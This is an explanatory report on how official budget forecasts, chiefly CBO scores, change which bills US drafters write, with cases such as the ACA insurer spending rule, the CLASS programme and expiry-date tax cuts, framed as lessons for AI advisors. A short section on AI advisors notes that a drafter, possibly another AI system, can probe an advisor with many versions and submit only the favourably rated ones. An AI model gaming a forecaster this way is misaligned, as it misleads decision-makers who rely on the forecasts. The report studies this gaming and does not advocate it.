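# How official forecasts reshape the options decision-makers consider, and what follows for AI advisors

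## What an official score is and how a forecast can change a choice

Many governments employ forecasters to estimate what a policy would cost or achieve before anyone votes on it. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency of about 270 people, mostly economists and policy analysts, does this for Congress. CBO is best known for its scores, the official estimates of how bills would change federal spending, revenue and the deficit. Lawmakers use scores as intended, to help decide how to vote. But when a budget rule or political promise depends on the score, the people writing a bill also have a reason to revise it until it gets the score they want, and some proposals never get written. Any forecaster, including an AI system, could have this effect if its estimates determine which proposals survive.

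### What CBO does

Congress created CBO in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, after several years of fighting with presidents over who controlled federal money. Richard Nixon had been signing spending bills and then refusing to spend the funds on programmes he opposed. Congress also had no way to look at the budget as a whole, so the president's plan was the only complete one. The budget scholar Philip Joyce (2024) recounts in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50* that the House and the Senate wanted different agencies. Robert Reischauer, who ran CBO from 1989 to 1995, compared the House's idea to a manhole. Staff would lift the cover and drop in a bill, and after some grinding a slip of paper with the cost would come back up. The Senate wanted an agency that also analysed policy, and its candidate, Alice Rivlin, became the first director.

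CBO does much of its work before a bill's drafting is over. In the manhole version, a forecast can do little to change the bill's text because it arrives after drafting has ended.

A score is the difference between two projections, one with the bill and one without it. The projection without the bill is called the baseline. It covers the ten-year period that Congress uses for budgeting, called the budget window. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), the agency assumes that current tax and spending laws will generally stay in place and doesn't try to predict how Congress might change them. The baseline serves as a benchmark for measuring bills, and an earlier edition states that baseline projections are not predictions.

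By law, CBO must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. Mark Hadley (2024), CBO's chief operating officer, puts the usual number at 600 to 800 a year in *The Intersection of Legislative Drafting and Federal Budgeting*. The agency has also estimated the cost of about 400 bills a year that the House handles through a fast procedure for mostly uncontroversial business. Together, these roughly account for the thousand or so published estimates it now reports. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, a separate body within Congress, produces the numbers for most tax provisions, and CBO includes them in its own estimates. CBO aims each estimate at the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so the true cost should be above it about as often as below.

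CBO formally estimates only a small share of the bills members propose. By Joyce's count, members introduced more than 4,600 bills a year on average between 1995 and 2009, and committees sent only 531 of them to the floor. Before a bill gets that far, CBO's analysts answer thousands of requests a year for informal help, by phone, by email and in meetings. Committee staff send a tentative idea or draft text, and the analysts reply with a preliminary number, often for a range of options. These numbers don't go through the review that formal estimates do, and CBO keeps them confidential until the proposal becomes public.

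In its *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates*, CBO explained that members need room to modify their proposals before making them public, and that they sometimes do so in response to preliminary estimates. Joyce goes a bit further and writes that it is "not at all unusual" for a committee to change a bill because the preliminary analysis shows a higher cost than the committee intended, or than it thinks it can defend. In the first case, the estimate exposes a drafting mistake, which is plainly useful. The second is quite different, because the bill does what its sponsor meant and the only problem is its estimated cost. Neither CBO nor Joyce counts how often each happens, and CBO's "sometimes" could include many cases.

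### Why an advisory number has force

CBO's estimates are advisory, and their force comes from the budget rules. CBO stresses that lawmakers can use the estimates to enforce those rules but need not, and that the House and Senate Budget Committees are responsible for enforcement.

Pay-as-you-go rules require that new laws on taxes and mandatory spending (spending that doesn't depend on annual appropriations, such as most of Medicare) do not add to the deficit overall. Reconciliation is a procedure in which Congress first sets budget targets for particular committees and the Senate then limits debate on the resulting bill. Because of that limit, supporters don't need the usual three-fifths vote to end debate, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Reconciliation Process*. A point of order is a member's objection that a bill breaks a rule. Waiving most budgetary points of order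 takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Points of Order*.

Some of these limits are exact dollar amounts. The budget resolution the Senate adopted for fiscal year 2026 instructed two committees in each chamber to write legislation, and each could raise the deficit by no more than $70 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 33*. That limit is more precise than a cost estimate, which aims at the middle of a wide range. Bills that score $69 billion and $71 billion are practically equal in cost, and CBO would acknowledge that it can't confidently tell them apart, but only the first complies. So the drafter of the $71 billion bill has a strong incentive to find $1 billion in savings and almost no incentive to find more.

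Congress can also set the rules aside. Under the pay-as-you-go statute of 2010, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, keeps a running tally of how new laws affect the deficit, and the president must order automatic spending cuts if the tally shows a net increase in the deficit at the end of the year. No president has ever had to order them. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) attributes this to Congress, which excluded or erased about $17 trillion from the ten-year tally between 2010 and 2025.

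A score's influence therefore depends on politics as much as on law. Joyce finds that CBO has the most influence when the public is paying attention to deficits, or when a president has promised that a bill won't add to them. He thinks its influence on the overall budget has been more limited over the past 15 years or so. He sees its largest consistent effect in the day-to-day estimating of individual bills.

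### Conventions and predictions

Every score combines predictions with scoring conventions. The predictions include how many people will claim a benefit, how much farmers will plant, and what a hospital will do when its payment rate falls. The conventions are rules about what a score counts and how, such as the ten-year window and CBO's practice of taking each bill as written, without considering whether a later Congress will amend it. The scorekeepers (the two Budget Committees, CBO and OMB) also share 16 written guidelines.

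Suppose a bill pays for extra investigators to catch fraud in a benefit programme. Forecasters may fully expect this to save money, but by convention the bill's official score must include the investigators' salaries and leave out the savings. Under guideline 14 in OMB's *Scorekeeping Guidelines* (2025), a law that directly funds administration or programme management gets no credit for the savings or revenue that follow. CBO may describe these effects alongside its estimate, and it can build them into its baseline once the bill becomes law.

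The choice of baseline can matter even more. In June 2025 CBO scored the Senate's large tax and spending bill twice, once against its own baseline and once against a baseline that the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee had adjusted to reflect current tax policy, as CBO explained in a letter to Senator Jeff Merkley. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reported that the bill would add nearly $3.3 trillion to deficits over a decade by the first estimate and save $507.6 billion by the second. The gap of about $3.8 trillion came from the choice of baseline, not from different assumptions about how taxpayers would behave.

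Predictions and conventions both shape bills, but they go wrong in different ways. A prediction is wrong when events turn out differently. CBO (2025) lists six common reasons for uncertainty, including vague legislative language, thin data and unexpected behaviour, and better evidence helps with most of them. Predictions can also sometimes be checked later. A convention fails when it makes the score measure something other than what lawmakers care about, and better forecasting doesn't fix that. Even a forecaster with perfect foresight would leave out the investigators' savings if they followed guideline 14. The only remedy is to change the convention, which for the shared guidelines requires all the scorekeepers to agree.

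Drafters can plan around conventions with near certainty because conventions are public and stable. A flaw in a prediction is harder to exploit because the drafter first has to find it, probably by submitting several versions and comparing their scores.

Conventions are still useful because they keep scores comparable across bills and years. Taking bills as written also means that CBO doesn't have to publish guesses about what Congress, its employer, will do next. Conventions can also determine which predictions a score includes. A standard estimate, for example, includes people's likely responses to a bill but assumes that the bill won't change the size of the whole economy.

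### Three effects of a forecast

A hypothetical programme gives rural clinics $12 billion a year in grants. A forecast about it could change things in three ways.

A forecast could change the result of an option without changing the option itself. Suppose Congress passes the programme exactly as drafted, and the official forecast is that few clinics will apply. Equipment suppliers read the forecast and decide not to expand, and clinics that can't get equipment don't apply. Computer scientists call this performative prediction, a prediction that influences the outcome it predicts, and have worked out a good deal of its mathematics.

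A score could change which option Congress chooses. For example, members might choose between two finished bills, and pick the one scored at $90 billion over the one scored at $120 billion because it is cheaper. This is the ordinary use of a forecast, and it is not a concern if the numbers are sound.

A forecast can also change which options exist. The option set is the collection of proposals that somebody has drafted and put before the people who decide. If drafters know the score in advance, or can guess it, they will alter some proposals and drop others before anyone votes. This effect is the main subject of this report, and it is easy to miss because an accurate comparison of the bills under consideration can still leave out the best one.

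Now give the clinic programme a limit: its score may not exceed $100 billion over ten years. Ignore inflation and interest, and assume that the programme spends its full $12 billion in every year that it runs. If it starts at once, the score is 12 × 10 = $120 billion, which is too much. If it starts two years later, only eight years of spending fall inside the window, and the score is 12 × 8 = $96 billion. The delayed version complies, and its yearly cost hasn't changed at all. The drafter had other ways to reach the same number:

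| Draft | Cost per year while running | Score (years 1–10) | Cost in years 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at once | $12 billion | $120 billion | $120 billion |
| Starts two years later | $12 billion | $96 billion | $120 billion |
| Starts at once, but smaller | $9.6 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| Starts at once, ends after year 8 | $12 billion | $96 billion | $0 |

The last three drafts have the same score but are quite different policies. One makes clinics wait for the money, another permanently gives them a fifth less, and the third cuts them off after eight years unless a later Congress acts. Since all three score the same, the drafter will choose between them based on other preferences. A drafter who wants a large permanent programme will choose the delay.

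The delayed draft's ten-year cost is correctly forecast at $96 billion, and the delay does save the government $24 billion that it would otherwise have spent in the first two years. Gaming means changing a proposal so that its forecast improves while the thing the forecast is meant to measure does not. If the limit exists to control spending over the next ten years, the delay is an honest way to comply. But the delay is gaming if the limit is meant to control how large a lasting commitment the government takes on, because from the third year onwards the commitment is as large as before. Budget rules seldom state their purpose precisely enough to show which case applies.

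The Senate has a partial defence. A rule on the Senate Budget Committee's list allows a point of order against a bill that would raise deficits by more than $5 billion in any of the four decades after the window. Without offsetting savings, both the delayed programme and the smaller one would break that rule by a wide margin. The draft that ends after eight years would not, even if everyone involved expects a later Congress to extend it. Joyce describes tax writers using end dates in this way to satisfy a similar rule for reconciliation bills. Making it harder to delay a programme's costs seems to have made end dates more attractive.

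Confidentiality makes this harder to see from outside. If the drafter had sent the first version to CBO privately, the $120 billion estimate would have stayed private too. The public record would contain one bill, well under its limit, with no sign of an earlier version.

### AI advisors

An AI advisor is an AI system that forecasts the results of a decision-maker's options and may also suggest options. Its forecasts can change how an option turns out, because people may adjust their behaviour in response, and which option is chosen, because the decision-maker may rely on them. Whoever drafts the proposals, whether a person or another AI system, can also test many versions on the advisor and submit only the ones it rates well.

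## Case records: bills rewritten to fit a forecast

When a bill scores just under a limit, its drafters may have trimmed it to fit, or it may have cost that much all along. A convincing case of rewriting needs evidence that the drafters knew the rule or could guess how a given text would score, and an earlier version to show what changed once they knew. It also needs evidence to rule out other obvious explanations, such as a shortage of votes or a good policy reason for the new wording.

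The best-documented case comes from the health reform that became the Affordable Care Act of 2010. In December 2009 CBO put a threshold in writing, and six days later Senate leaders released a text that matched it exactly. Few records are this complete, partly because CBO keeps its preliminary estimates confidential.

### The insurer spending rule

Several senators wanted to limit the share of premiums that health insurers could keep for overhead and profit. The industry calls the share spent on medical care the medical loss ratio. At a ratio of 80 percent, an insurer spends 80 cents of every premium dollar on care. The senators proposed a minimum ratio and would have required any insurer that fell short to give its customers refunds.

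Such a rule moves money between insurers and their customers and hardly touches the Treasury. The reason a budget office's opinion matters anyway goes back to President Clinton's failed health plan. Under that plan, employers and individuals would have had to pay premiums to new bodies called health alliances, which would then have paid the insurers. CBO had to decide whether these premiums were private payments or federal receipts.

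*An Analysis of the Administration's Health Proposal*, which CBO published in February 1994, found no clear precedent for whether the plan's premiums belonged in the federal budget. The budget included a health programme for retired coal miners, even though the programme's money never passed through the Treasury. But it left out the boards that collect compulsory fees from farmers to promote dairy products and cut flowers. CBO decided that the premiums belonged in the government's accounts because federal law would create the right to insurance, compel people to pay for it and set most of the terms. It suggested showing them separately, as the budget does with Social Security, and stressed that its view was only advisory.

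This was a scoring convention, not a prediction. CBO's suggested presentation added $513 billion to both federal receipts and federal spending for 2004, with no significant effect on the deficit. CBO sensibly wanted to prevent gaming. If the alliances stayed outside the federal budget, Congress could cut the government's payments to them for Medicaid patients and record a saving, while employers and families made up the difference through higher premiums.

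The decision still hurt the plan. The economist Donald Marron (2009), who had worked at CBO, called it a "key blow" in *When Do Regulations Turn Private Insurance into Government Insurance?*, because it helped opponents portray the plan as a big expansion of government. This damage is hard to separate from the effect of the cost estimate in the same report. CBO projected that the plan would raise deficits by more than $70 billion between 1995 and 2000, while the administration expected it to lower them by about $60 billion. According to the Catholic Health Association's *Policymakers Must Be Candid About the Costs of Reform*, the report's release set off claims that the plan was dead. Reischauer, then CBO's director, told a House committee he feared people would use the report to undercut a serious discussion of reform.

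Congressional leaders didn't want a repeat in 2009. As Marron recounts, they asked CBO early on how it would decide which insurance proposals belonged in the budget. In a short brief that May, CBO wrote that the main question was whether a proposal would make health insurance "an essentially governmental program", with little choice left to buyers and sellers. So the drafters knew the rule seven months before the final text, but only in general terms, since the brief's test contained no minimum ratio.

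The proposed ratio moved around a good deal that autumn:

| Date (2009) | Version | Minimum share of premiums spent on care |
|---|---|---|
| September–October | Senator Jay Rockefeller's amendment in the Finance Committee | 85 percent, for insurers on the bill's new marketplaces |
| November | House bill | 80 or 85 percent (accounts differ) |
| November | Senate bill | 80 percent for group policies, 75 percent for individual ones |
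| Early December | Amendment by Senators Al Franken, Rockefeller and Blanche Lincoln | 90 percent |
| 13 December | CBO's memo | Stays off the budget at 80 percent (individual and small-group) and 85 percent (large-group); goes on the budget at 90 percent |
| 19 December | Senate leaders' amendment | 80 percent (individual and small-group), 85 percent (large-group) |

Rockefeller's committee amendment was withdrawn without a vote. The staff history in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Delivering Better Health Care Value to Consumers* (2014) attributes the withdrawal to the lack of a CBO estimate. The November Senate figures come from an article reposted by the political blog 26dems (2009). For the House bill, the blogger Patrick Appel gives 80 percent in *How Has The Bill Changed?*, and the trade magazine Managed Care (2010) gives 85. Appel describes the jump to 90 percent as compensation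 for the loss of the public option, a proposed government-run insurer.

CBO's *Budgetary Treatment of Proposals to Regulate Medical Loss Ratios*, the memo of 13 December, begins with the options of an insurer below the minimum ratio. The insurer could accept lower profits, spend less on managing its patients' care, pay the refunds, or leave the market. If it raised premiums to cover the refunds, it would have to refund the increase as well. CBO thought that a rule affecting most insurers would leave customers with fewer sellers and fewer kinds of policy, which, combined with the rest of the bill, would make insurance essentially governmental. So CBO looked for the levels above which a minimum would affect a "significant minority" of insurers, and arrived at 80 percent for the individual and small-group markets and 85 percent for large groups.

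CBO did not rule on the numbers between these levels and 90 percent, and it admitted that a precise cutoff was difficult to set. Appel therefore goes too far in saying that anything higher than the final figures would have made insurers part of the government. But a drafter who wanted the strictest rule that was certain to be safe would choose exactly 80 and 85.

Those numbers were to some extent likely anyway. Earlier versions had used 80, and at least one had used 85. Both are also round numbers close to insurers' existing figures in the group markets. The Senate Commerce Committee history gives 2009 averages for six large for-profit insurers of 81.2 percent in small groups and 85.1 percent in large ones. A senator looking for a moderate minimum could have chosen 80 and 85 based on these figures.

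The individual market is harder to explain this way. The average there was only 73.6 percent, so the November bill's 75 was the more natural choice. CBO's level was higher because it expected the rest of the bill to push ratios up in that market. The earlier versions in the table also have no separate figures for small and large groups. The final text matches CBO's memo in all three markets, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The committee's staff also wrote that CBO's determination "guided" the choice of levels, but they described it as a determination that most insurers already met the levels, and they didn't mention the federal budget.

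The memo's role in the retreat from 90 percent is less certain. The Senate passed the bill with 60 votes, the number needed to end debate, so a single senator could have blocked the stricter rule regardless of what CBO wrote. None of these accounts reports such an objection, but private bargaining often leaves no record. The memo very probably explains why the final numbers were exactly 80, 80 and 85, but it may be only part of the reason they were lower than 90.

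The final rule was stricter than the November bill in the individual and large-group markets. CBO had identified a safe level, and the senators set the rule at that level.

Lowering the minimum wasn't gaming CBO's test, because the test concerned insurers' freedom and a lower minimum does leave them more of it. But CBO was deciding what counted as part of the federal budget, and its answer appears to have settled a separate question of consumer protection, which was how much of a premium should go to care. According to the article reposted by 26dems, private insurers' premiums totaled $817 billion that year, so each percentage point was worth roughly $8 billion.

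### CLASS and the five-year wait

The same law included the Community Living Assistance Services and Supports (CLASS) programme, which critics treat as a textbook case of gaming. It was to be a voluntary federal insurance scheme that would pay cash to people who needed help with everyday activities such as dressing and eating. Members would have to pay premiums for five years before they could claim benefits, so half of the ten-year budget window would pass before the first payment.

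To illustrate how this affects a score, here is an example with invented numbers that leaves out interest and running costs. Premiums bring in $10 billion a year. Benefits are zero for the first five years, $4 billion in the sixth, and rise by $2 billion a year after that.

| Year | Premiums ($ billion) | Benefits ($ billion) | Fund at end of year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 10 a year | 0 | 50 |
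| 6 | 10 | 4 | 56 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 62 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 62 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 60 |
| 11–16 | 10 a year | 14 rising to 24 | 6 |
| 17 | 10 | 26 | Empty, and 10 short |

Within the forecast window, the programme collects $100 billion in premiums and pays $40 billion in benefits, so it scores as a $60 billion saving. The fund is shrinking by year 10 and runs out in year 17. If the government kept paying benefits after that, it would spend $130 billion more than it collected in the second decade.

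In a letter of 6 July 2009, CBO described something similar for an early draft of CLASS. It estimated that the draft would reduce deficits by $58 billion over ten years, "chiefly" because of the five-year wait. The annual saving would peak at about $10 billion in 2015 and fall to $3 billion by 2019. At the assumed premiums and benefits, the reserve would then run out.

In *Gaming the Congressional Budget Office*, the political scientist Robert Saldin (2014) argues that the programme's designers built it around its score. Advocates for old and disabled people met weekly in Senator Edward Kennedy's office to work on it. They had seen earlier proposals for long-term care fail over their cost, and concluded that theirs had to fund itself. A score that showed savings would be even better, because the programme could then help pay for a larger bill and pass along with it. They reasoned that Congress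 could fix the flaws later. Saldin notes that private policies rarely make customers wait more than 100 days.

This is fairly good evidence that the drafters knew the rule, but weaker evidence that they changed anything because of it, since Saldin describes no earlier version with a shorter wait and quotes no designer who admits to choosing five years to improve the score. There is also a sound insurance reason for a long wait. Private insurers turn away applicants who are likely to need care soon, but CLASS had to accept everyone eligible, so without a wait people could have joined once they were already ill. The wait may have served both purposes. We can't tell from this record whether the designers would have settled for three years if Congress budgeted over twenty.

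The early surplus was real. Marron points out in *CLASS Act Fails the Offset Test* (2009) that a long-term insurer should take in more than it pays out in its early years. Marron objected to Congress's proposal to count the surplus towards the cost of expanding health coverage, because that cost would rise every year while the saving would soon shrink and eventually turn into a cost.

#### The solvency test

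Under pressure from a group of senators led by Judd Gregg, a Republican, Congress responded to the warnings by requiring that premiums keep the programme solvent for 75 years. Saldin says this change came at the last minute, but CBO's letter of 25 November 2009 already describes it in both the House and Senate versions.

Saldin quotes CBO's warning that CLASS would add to deficits "in a large and growing fashion" soon after the budget window. CBO wrote that in July about the earlier draft, and the warning applied only if the health secretary failed to correct the programme's finances. In November, CBO expected the revised programme to keep reducing deficits in its second decade, though by less, and then to add tens of billions of dollars to them in each later decade.

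It may seem odd that a solvent programme would add to deficits at all. The reason is the way the budget treats interest. The CLASS fund would lend its reserve to the Treasury and rely on the interest to pay part of its benefits. When the Treasury pays interest to a federal fund, one part of the government is paying another, and the transaction cancels out in the accounts. When the fund spends that interest on benefits, the money leaves the government and the deficit rises. (The Treasury also borrows less from the public in the meantime, but scores leave out the interest this saves.)

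The bill also had a better ten-year score with the solvency requirement. The July draft let workers and their nonworking spouses enroll at an average premium of $65 a month, and its ten-year saving was $58 billion. The House version let the same people enroll but included the solvency requirement, and the average premium rose to $146 and the saving to $102 billion. A program with higher premiums collects the extra money immediately but pays most of the benefits it funds after the ten-year window.

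For the same reason, adding less healthy members improved the score. CBO at first overlooked the nonworking spouses in the House bill. It expected the spouses who joined to be in worse health than the workers, so a solvent programme would have to charge everyone more to cover the spouses' future claims. Correcting the mistake raised the House bill's total deficit reduction from $109 billion to $138 billion, according to CBO's *Revised Estimate for H.R. 3962, the Affordable Health Care for America Act*. Yet CBO also expected the House version of CLASS to add more to deficits than the Senate's from the third decade on. The Senate's drafters left spouses out and gave up about $30 billion in projected ten-year savings, which is weak evidence that they cared about more than the score.

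#### How much CLASS mattered to the law

CBO's letter of 19 December 2009 estimated that the Senate bill would reduce deficits by $132 billion over ten years, with about $72 billion of this coming from CLASS. Saldin concludes that CLASS supplied more than half of the bill's savings and was by far its most important money saver. The first claim is true only of the net deficit reduction. The bill offset the $614 billion cost of expanding coverage with $483 billion from other spending changes, including CLASS, and $264 billion in revenue, so CLASS supplied about a tenth of the money raised or saved. The second claim is wrong, because smaller annual increases in Medicare's payment rates would save $186 billion and lower payments to private Medicare plans would save another $118 billion.

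On CBO's numbers, the bill would still have reduced deficits by about $60 billion without CLASS, so Democrats could have kept their promise that reform would not add to the deficit. Including CLASS raised the total, and they used the larger figure in public argument.

The programme never opened. Because it was voluntary and open to people in poor health, healthy people had good reason to stay out. Premiums would then have to rise, causing more healthy members to leave. CBO had explained this danger in its November letter, but the bill's total used a single number. The solvency rule required officials to certify that the programme was sound before starting it, and in October 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, announced that they couldn't find a version that worked. CBO responded in *The CLASS Long-Term Care Insurance Program* (2011) that its next baseline would assume the programme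 was not going ahead. Congress repealed the programme at the start of 2013.

### Expiry dates and a spending ceiling

The 2001 tax cuts used timing differently. Saldin describes how the cuts for high earners phased in slowly, with most of the money arriving late in the ten-year window, and how the whole package was set to expire in 2010. Both features lowered the ten-year cost. Supporters could expect a later Congress to extend the cuts rather than let taxes jump.

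The drafters surely knew the rules here, but Saldin again gives no earlier version of the bill to compare. The end date may also have had less to do with the score than with the rule against reconciliation bills that raise deficits after the budget window. Either way, the date came from the budget process, and it's hard to think of an economic argument for cutting taxes until 2010 and then raising them again. The baseline also assumed that the cuts would end on schedule, so extending them would score as a new cost. The 2025 change of baseline removed this difficulty for a later set of tax cuts.

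A small provision in the Tax Increase Prevention and Reconciliation Act of 2005 is a purer example of gaming. The bill cut taxes and needed some tax increases to stay within its limit. Marron explains that one of them let more people convert traditional retirement accounts into Roth accounts. Savers pay tax on a traditional account when they take the money out and on a Roth account when they put it in, so converting brings the tax forward. The provision improved the bill's score by raising revenue inside the window, but it lost a significant amount in the long run.

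In his 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush set a ceiling of $400 billion for a new Medicare drug benefit. CBO estimated that the final law would cost $395 billion. Saldin emphasises how unevenly the costs were spread, with just over $10 billion in the first two years combined, $40 billion in the fourth and $65 billion in the tenth.

Some of this delay was unavoidable. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who directed CBO at the time, recalls in an interview, Statecraft's *How to Forecast the American Budget*, that no insurance of this kind existed. The government, insurers and drug companies had to create a market from nothing, and the benefit began in 2006 because it took that long to set up. The slow start is therefore poor evidence of gaming. The total is better evidence, because drafters who could get preliminary estimates as they worked are unlikely to have come in $5 billion under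 the president's ceiling by luck. Proof would require seeing the drafts they abandoned.

The administration also had its own cost estimate of $534 billion, well above the $400 billion ceiling that the bill had been adjusted to fit. It withheld this estimate until after Bush had signed the law. Saldin attributes the figure to OMB, though it more likely came from Medicare's own actuaries. The two official estimates differed by $139 billion, nearly 28 times the margin by which the law met its ceiling under the lower one. The House passed the bill very narrowly, after its leaders held the vote open to change members' minds. Saldin thinks it would probably have failed if members had known the higher number.

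### The case for scoring

The alternative to an official score is often a politician's guess. Saldin, a critic of the current system, describes how President Lyndon Johnson hurried Medicare through Congress in 1965 while deliberately understating its cost. An independent estimate makes that much harder. It also gives some force to a promise like the one Democrats made in 2009, because someone outside the party will check the figures.

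Most of the money that paid for the Affordable Care Act was a real loss to somebody. Hospitals and private Medicare plans would receive less than they otherwise would have, and high earners would pay a higher payroll tax. The amendment of 19 December, for example, made the coverage expansion about $23 billion more expensive before offsets and raised about $26 billion in revenue elsewhere, mostly from a further increase in that payroll tax. Here too, the need for a good score changed the text, but in the way a budget rule should.

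The same amendment also saved money in a less creditable way, by dropping the bill's 0.5 percent rise in Medicare's fees for doctors. That left in place a 21 percent cut due in 2010 under existing law. The baseline already included this cut, so keeping it added nothing to the bill's estimated cost. If Congress cancelled the cut later, the expense would be counted in another bill.

Scorekeepers can also close a loophole once they understand it. Federal loan guarantees once had the same flaw as CLASS. The government collected fees up front, which improved the budget inside the window, and paid for defaults after it closed. Marron notes that a special form of accounting solved this in the early 1990s. The budget now records the expected subsidy when the government makes the commitment. Similar treatment would have counted CLASS's future benefits against its premiums from the start. A programme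 whose premiums and interest just covered its costs would then have scored close to zero, so it could not have helped pay for anything else.

Scores also keep projects out of bills altogether. Holtz-Eakin says that the real anger he met as director came from members who had promised a project back home, often a cheap one, and lost it because the score was still too high. He says major legislation seldom provoked such anger. Some of the lost projects were presumably wasteful, though others may have been worth building. Almost nobody outside the negotiations would know that the projects had been proposed, let alone which ones had merit.

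The main weakness of arguing from famous cases is that they aren't a representative sample. Most of the cases above are on record because somebody was angry about the result, and writers on budget gimmicks look for gimmicks. When a private estimate persuades a committee to drop a bad idea, it causes no scandal and usually nobody writes about it. The cases show that drafters sometimes write bills to fit the score, but not how often this happens or whether it usually makes bills better or worse.

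A request that is dropped may leave little record, as one of Holtz-Eakin's stories shows. Before the invasion of Iraq, members of Congress asked CBO to score a bill giving extra benefits to the families of service members killed there. CBO would have had to forecast how many would die. Its analysts studied the street fighting in Grozny and the earlier war over Kuwait, and they could have produced a number. Holtz-Eakin persuaded the members to withdraw the request, and he mentioned it to an interviewer years later.

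## Surveys of drafters and counts of bills

Measuring how often drafters rewrite bills to suit a score requires questioning many drafters or counting many bills. Two law professors, Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman, interviewed more than a hundred congressional staff and concluded that such rewriting is routine. In 1996, CBO began flagging and counting bills that impose large costs on states or businesses. The number of flagged bills fell for a few years, which looked like the effect of a forecast on what Congress wrote, but then it rose again.

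### What congressional staff said

Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 congressional staff in 2011 and 2012. Most were lawyers who worked for committees or for the Offices of the Legislative Counsel, the nonpartisan offices that put much of Congress's legislation into legal language. Each interview had up to 171 questions. Respondents could comment on any answer, and they made more than 4,000 comments in total.

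Most of the questions had nothing to do with budgets. The professors wanted to know whether drafters follow the rules that judges use to interpret unclear laws, such as the presumption that a word keeps the same meaning throughout a statute. But the staff kept bringing up other influences on their work, including the budget score. Bressman and Gluck (2014), in the second part of *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, write that the score has "an enormous impact on statutory language". One drafter told them, "In tax and spending programs you live and die by the score." In *Broken Budgeting*, Sarin (2026) quotes their finding that drafters "routinely change bill text to bring legislation within a budgetary goal".

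"Routinely" is the professors' summary of what they heard from staff. The staff raised the subject themselves, which makes their comments better evidence, but volunteered comments are hard to turn into a percentage. If 40 people out of 137 mention the score, the other 97 may disagree, or they may not have thought of it. Even a firm figure for the share of drafters who have changed a bill to meet a target wouldn't give the share of bills changed this way.

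The 137 respondents were volunteers from among about 650 congressional lawyers in the relevant jobs, so they may not be representative. Gluck and Bressman compared them with a random selection of their colleagues and found no significant difference in party, chamber or majority status. The volunteers were older and had gone to higher-ranked law schools, though these details were missing for nearly half of each group. People who agree to a long interview about statutory interpretation probably care more about the subject than most, but that gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the importance of CBO.

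Gluck has a stake in the answer. Before the survey came out, Gluck (2012) proposed in a blog post, *The "CBO Canon" and the Debate Over Tax Credits*, that when a law is ambiguous, courts should choose the reading that fits the assumptions behind the law's CBO score. The example was a dispute over whether the Affordable Care Act subsidised people who bought insurance on marketplaces run by the federal government, or only on those run by states. CBO's estimates had always assumed that it subsidised both groups, so Gluck argued that judges should too. That proposal is more persuasive if drafters write with the score in mind. But Gluck could also point to a 2010 *New York Times* report that Democrats adjusted the health bill whenever CBO found that part of it would miss their targets.

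Later interviews support the same conclusion. For *The Congressional Bureaucracy* (2020), Cross and Gluck interviewed more than twenty staff from nine nonpartisan offices, including CBO, between 2017 and 2019. They also interviewed twenty partisan staff to check the nonpartisan staff's view of their own importance. They conclude that economic estimates can affect members' understanding of a bill as much as its wording does, and sometimes more. They also found that the nonpartisan offices now do much of their work earlier in the process and further from public view. This evidence is only partly new, because Gluck worked on both projects and the later one also uses more than 30 interviews from the earlier one.

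Jarrod Shobe, a former drafter in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, takes a different view. He interviewed lawyers in that office and at the Congressional Research Service, as well as committee staff. His *Intertemporal Statutory Interpretation and the Evolution of Legislative Drafting* (2014) describes how Congress built up a large professional drafting operation over forty years. He barely mentions CBO in this history, and writes in a footnote that CBO and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, have "little influence on the drafting of statutes".

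Some of this disagreement may come from the division of labour in Congress. Bressman and Gluck found that the staff who work out a policy are often not the ones who write its text. By the time a legislative counsel receives instructions, the committee may already have settled on a version it can afford, so the counsel never sees the more expensive one. That can't be the whole explanation, because Shobe plays down CBO's role in developing policy as well as language. But he does so in a footnote justifying the omission of an office from the article, and he didn't set out to test CBO's influence. The interviews by Gluck and her colleagues deserve more weight, though the drafter who lived and died by the score was talking about tax and spending programmes, and someone who drafts criminal law may hardly think about it.

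The expected score can also shape a bill before anyone asks CBO for an estimate. Joyce (2021), in *Testimony of Philip G. Joyce*, told Congress that drafters sometimes have the likely score in mind from the start. When they do, no expensive draft exists, even in CBO's private files, so asking the drafters may be the only way to learn whether the score influenced the bill.

### Counting costly mandates

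Congress passed the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 in response to complaints that the federal government imposed requirements on states and businesses without considering their cost. The law defines a mandate mainly as an enforceable duty. A higher minimum wage is a mandate because states and firms must pay it to their workers.

Since January 1996, CBO has had to report on the mandates in nearly every bill that a committee approves, other than spending bills from the appropriations committees. It must say whether the mandates would cost state, local and tribal governments more than $50 million, or the private sector more than $100 million, in any of the first five years. These thresholds rise with inflation, and CBO lists them as $82 million and $164 million for 2019.

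If a bill's cost to governments exceeds the threshold and the bill doesn't provide money to cover it, any member can raise a point of order, and the chamber must then vote to waive the objection. A simple majority was enough during the law's first ten years. For private-sector mandates, a member can object if CBO's cost statement is missing, but not because the cost is too high.

Theresa Gullo and Patrice Gordon, who coordinated much of this work at CBO, published the yearly counts. *CBO's Activities Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, 1996-2000* (Gullo and Gordon 2001) gives the figures up to 2000, and *A Review of CBO's Activities Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (Gullo and Gordon 2006) extends them to 2005. The percentages below are shares of all the bills and other proposals that CBO reviewed for each kind of mandate.

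| Year | Above the threshold for governments | Above the threshold for the private sector |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 11 (1.5%) | 38 (5.6%) |
| 1997 | 8 (1.5%) | 18 (3.6%) |
| 1998 | 6 (1.1%) | 18 (3.4%) |
| 1999 | 4 (0.7%) | 20 (3.6%) |
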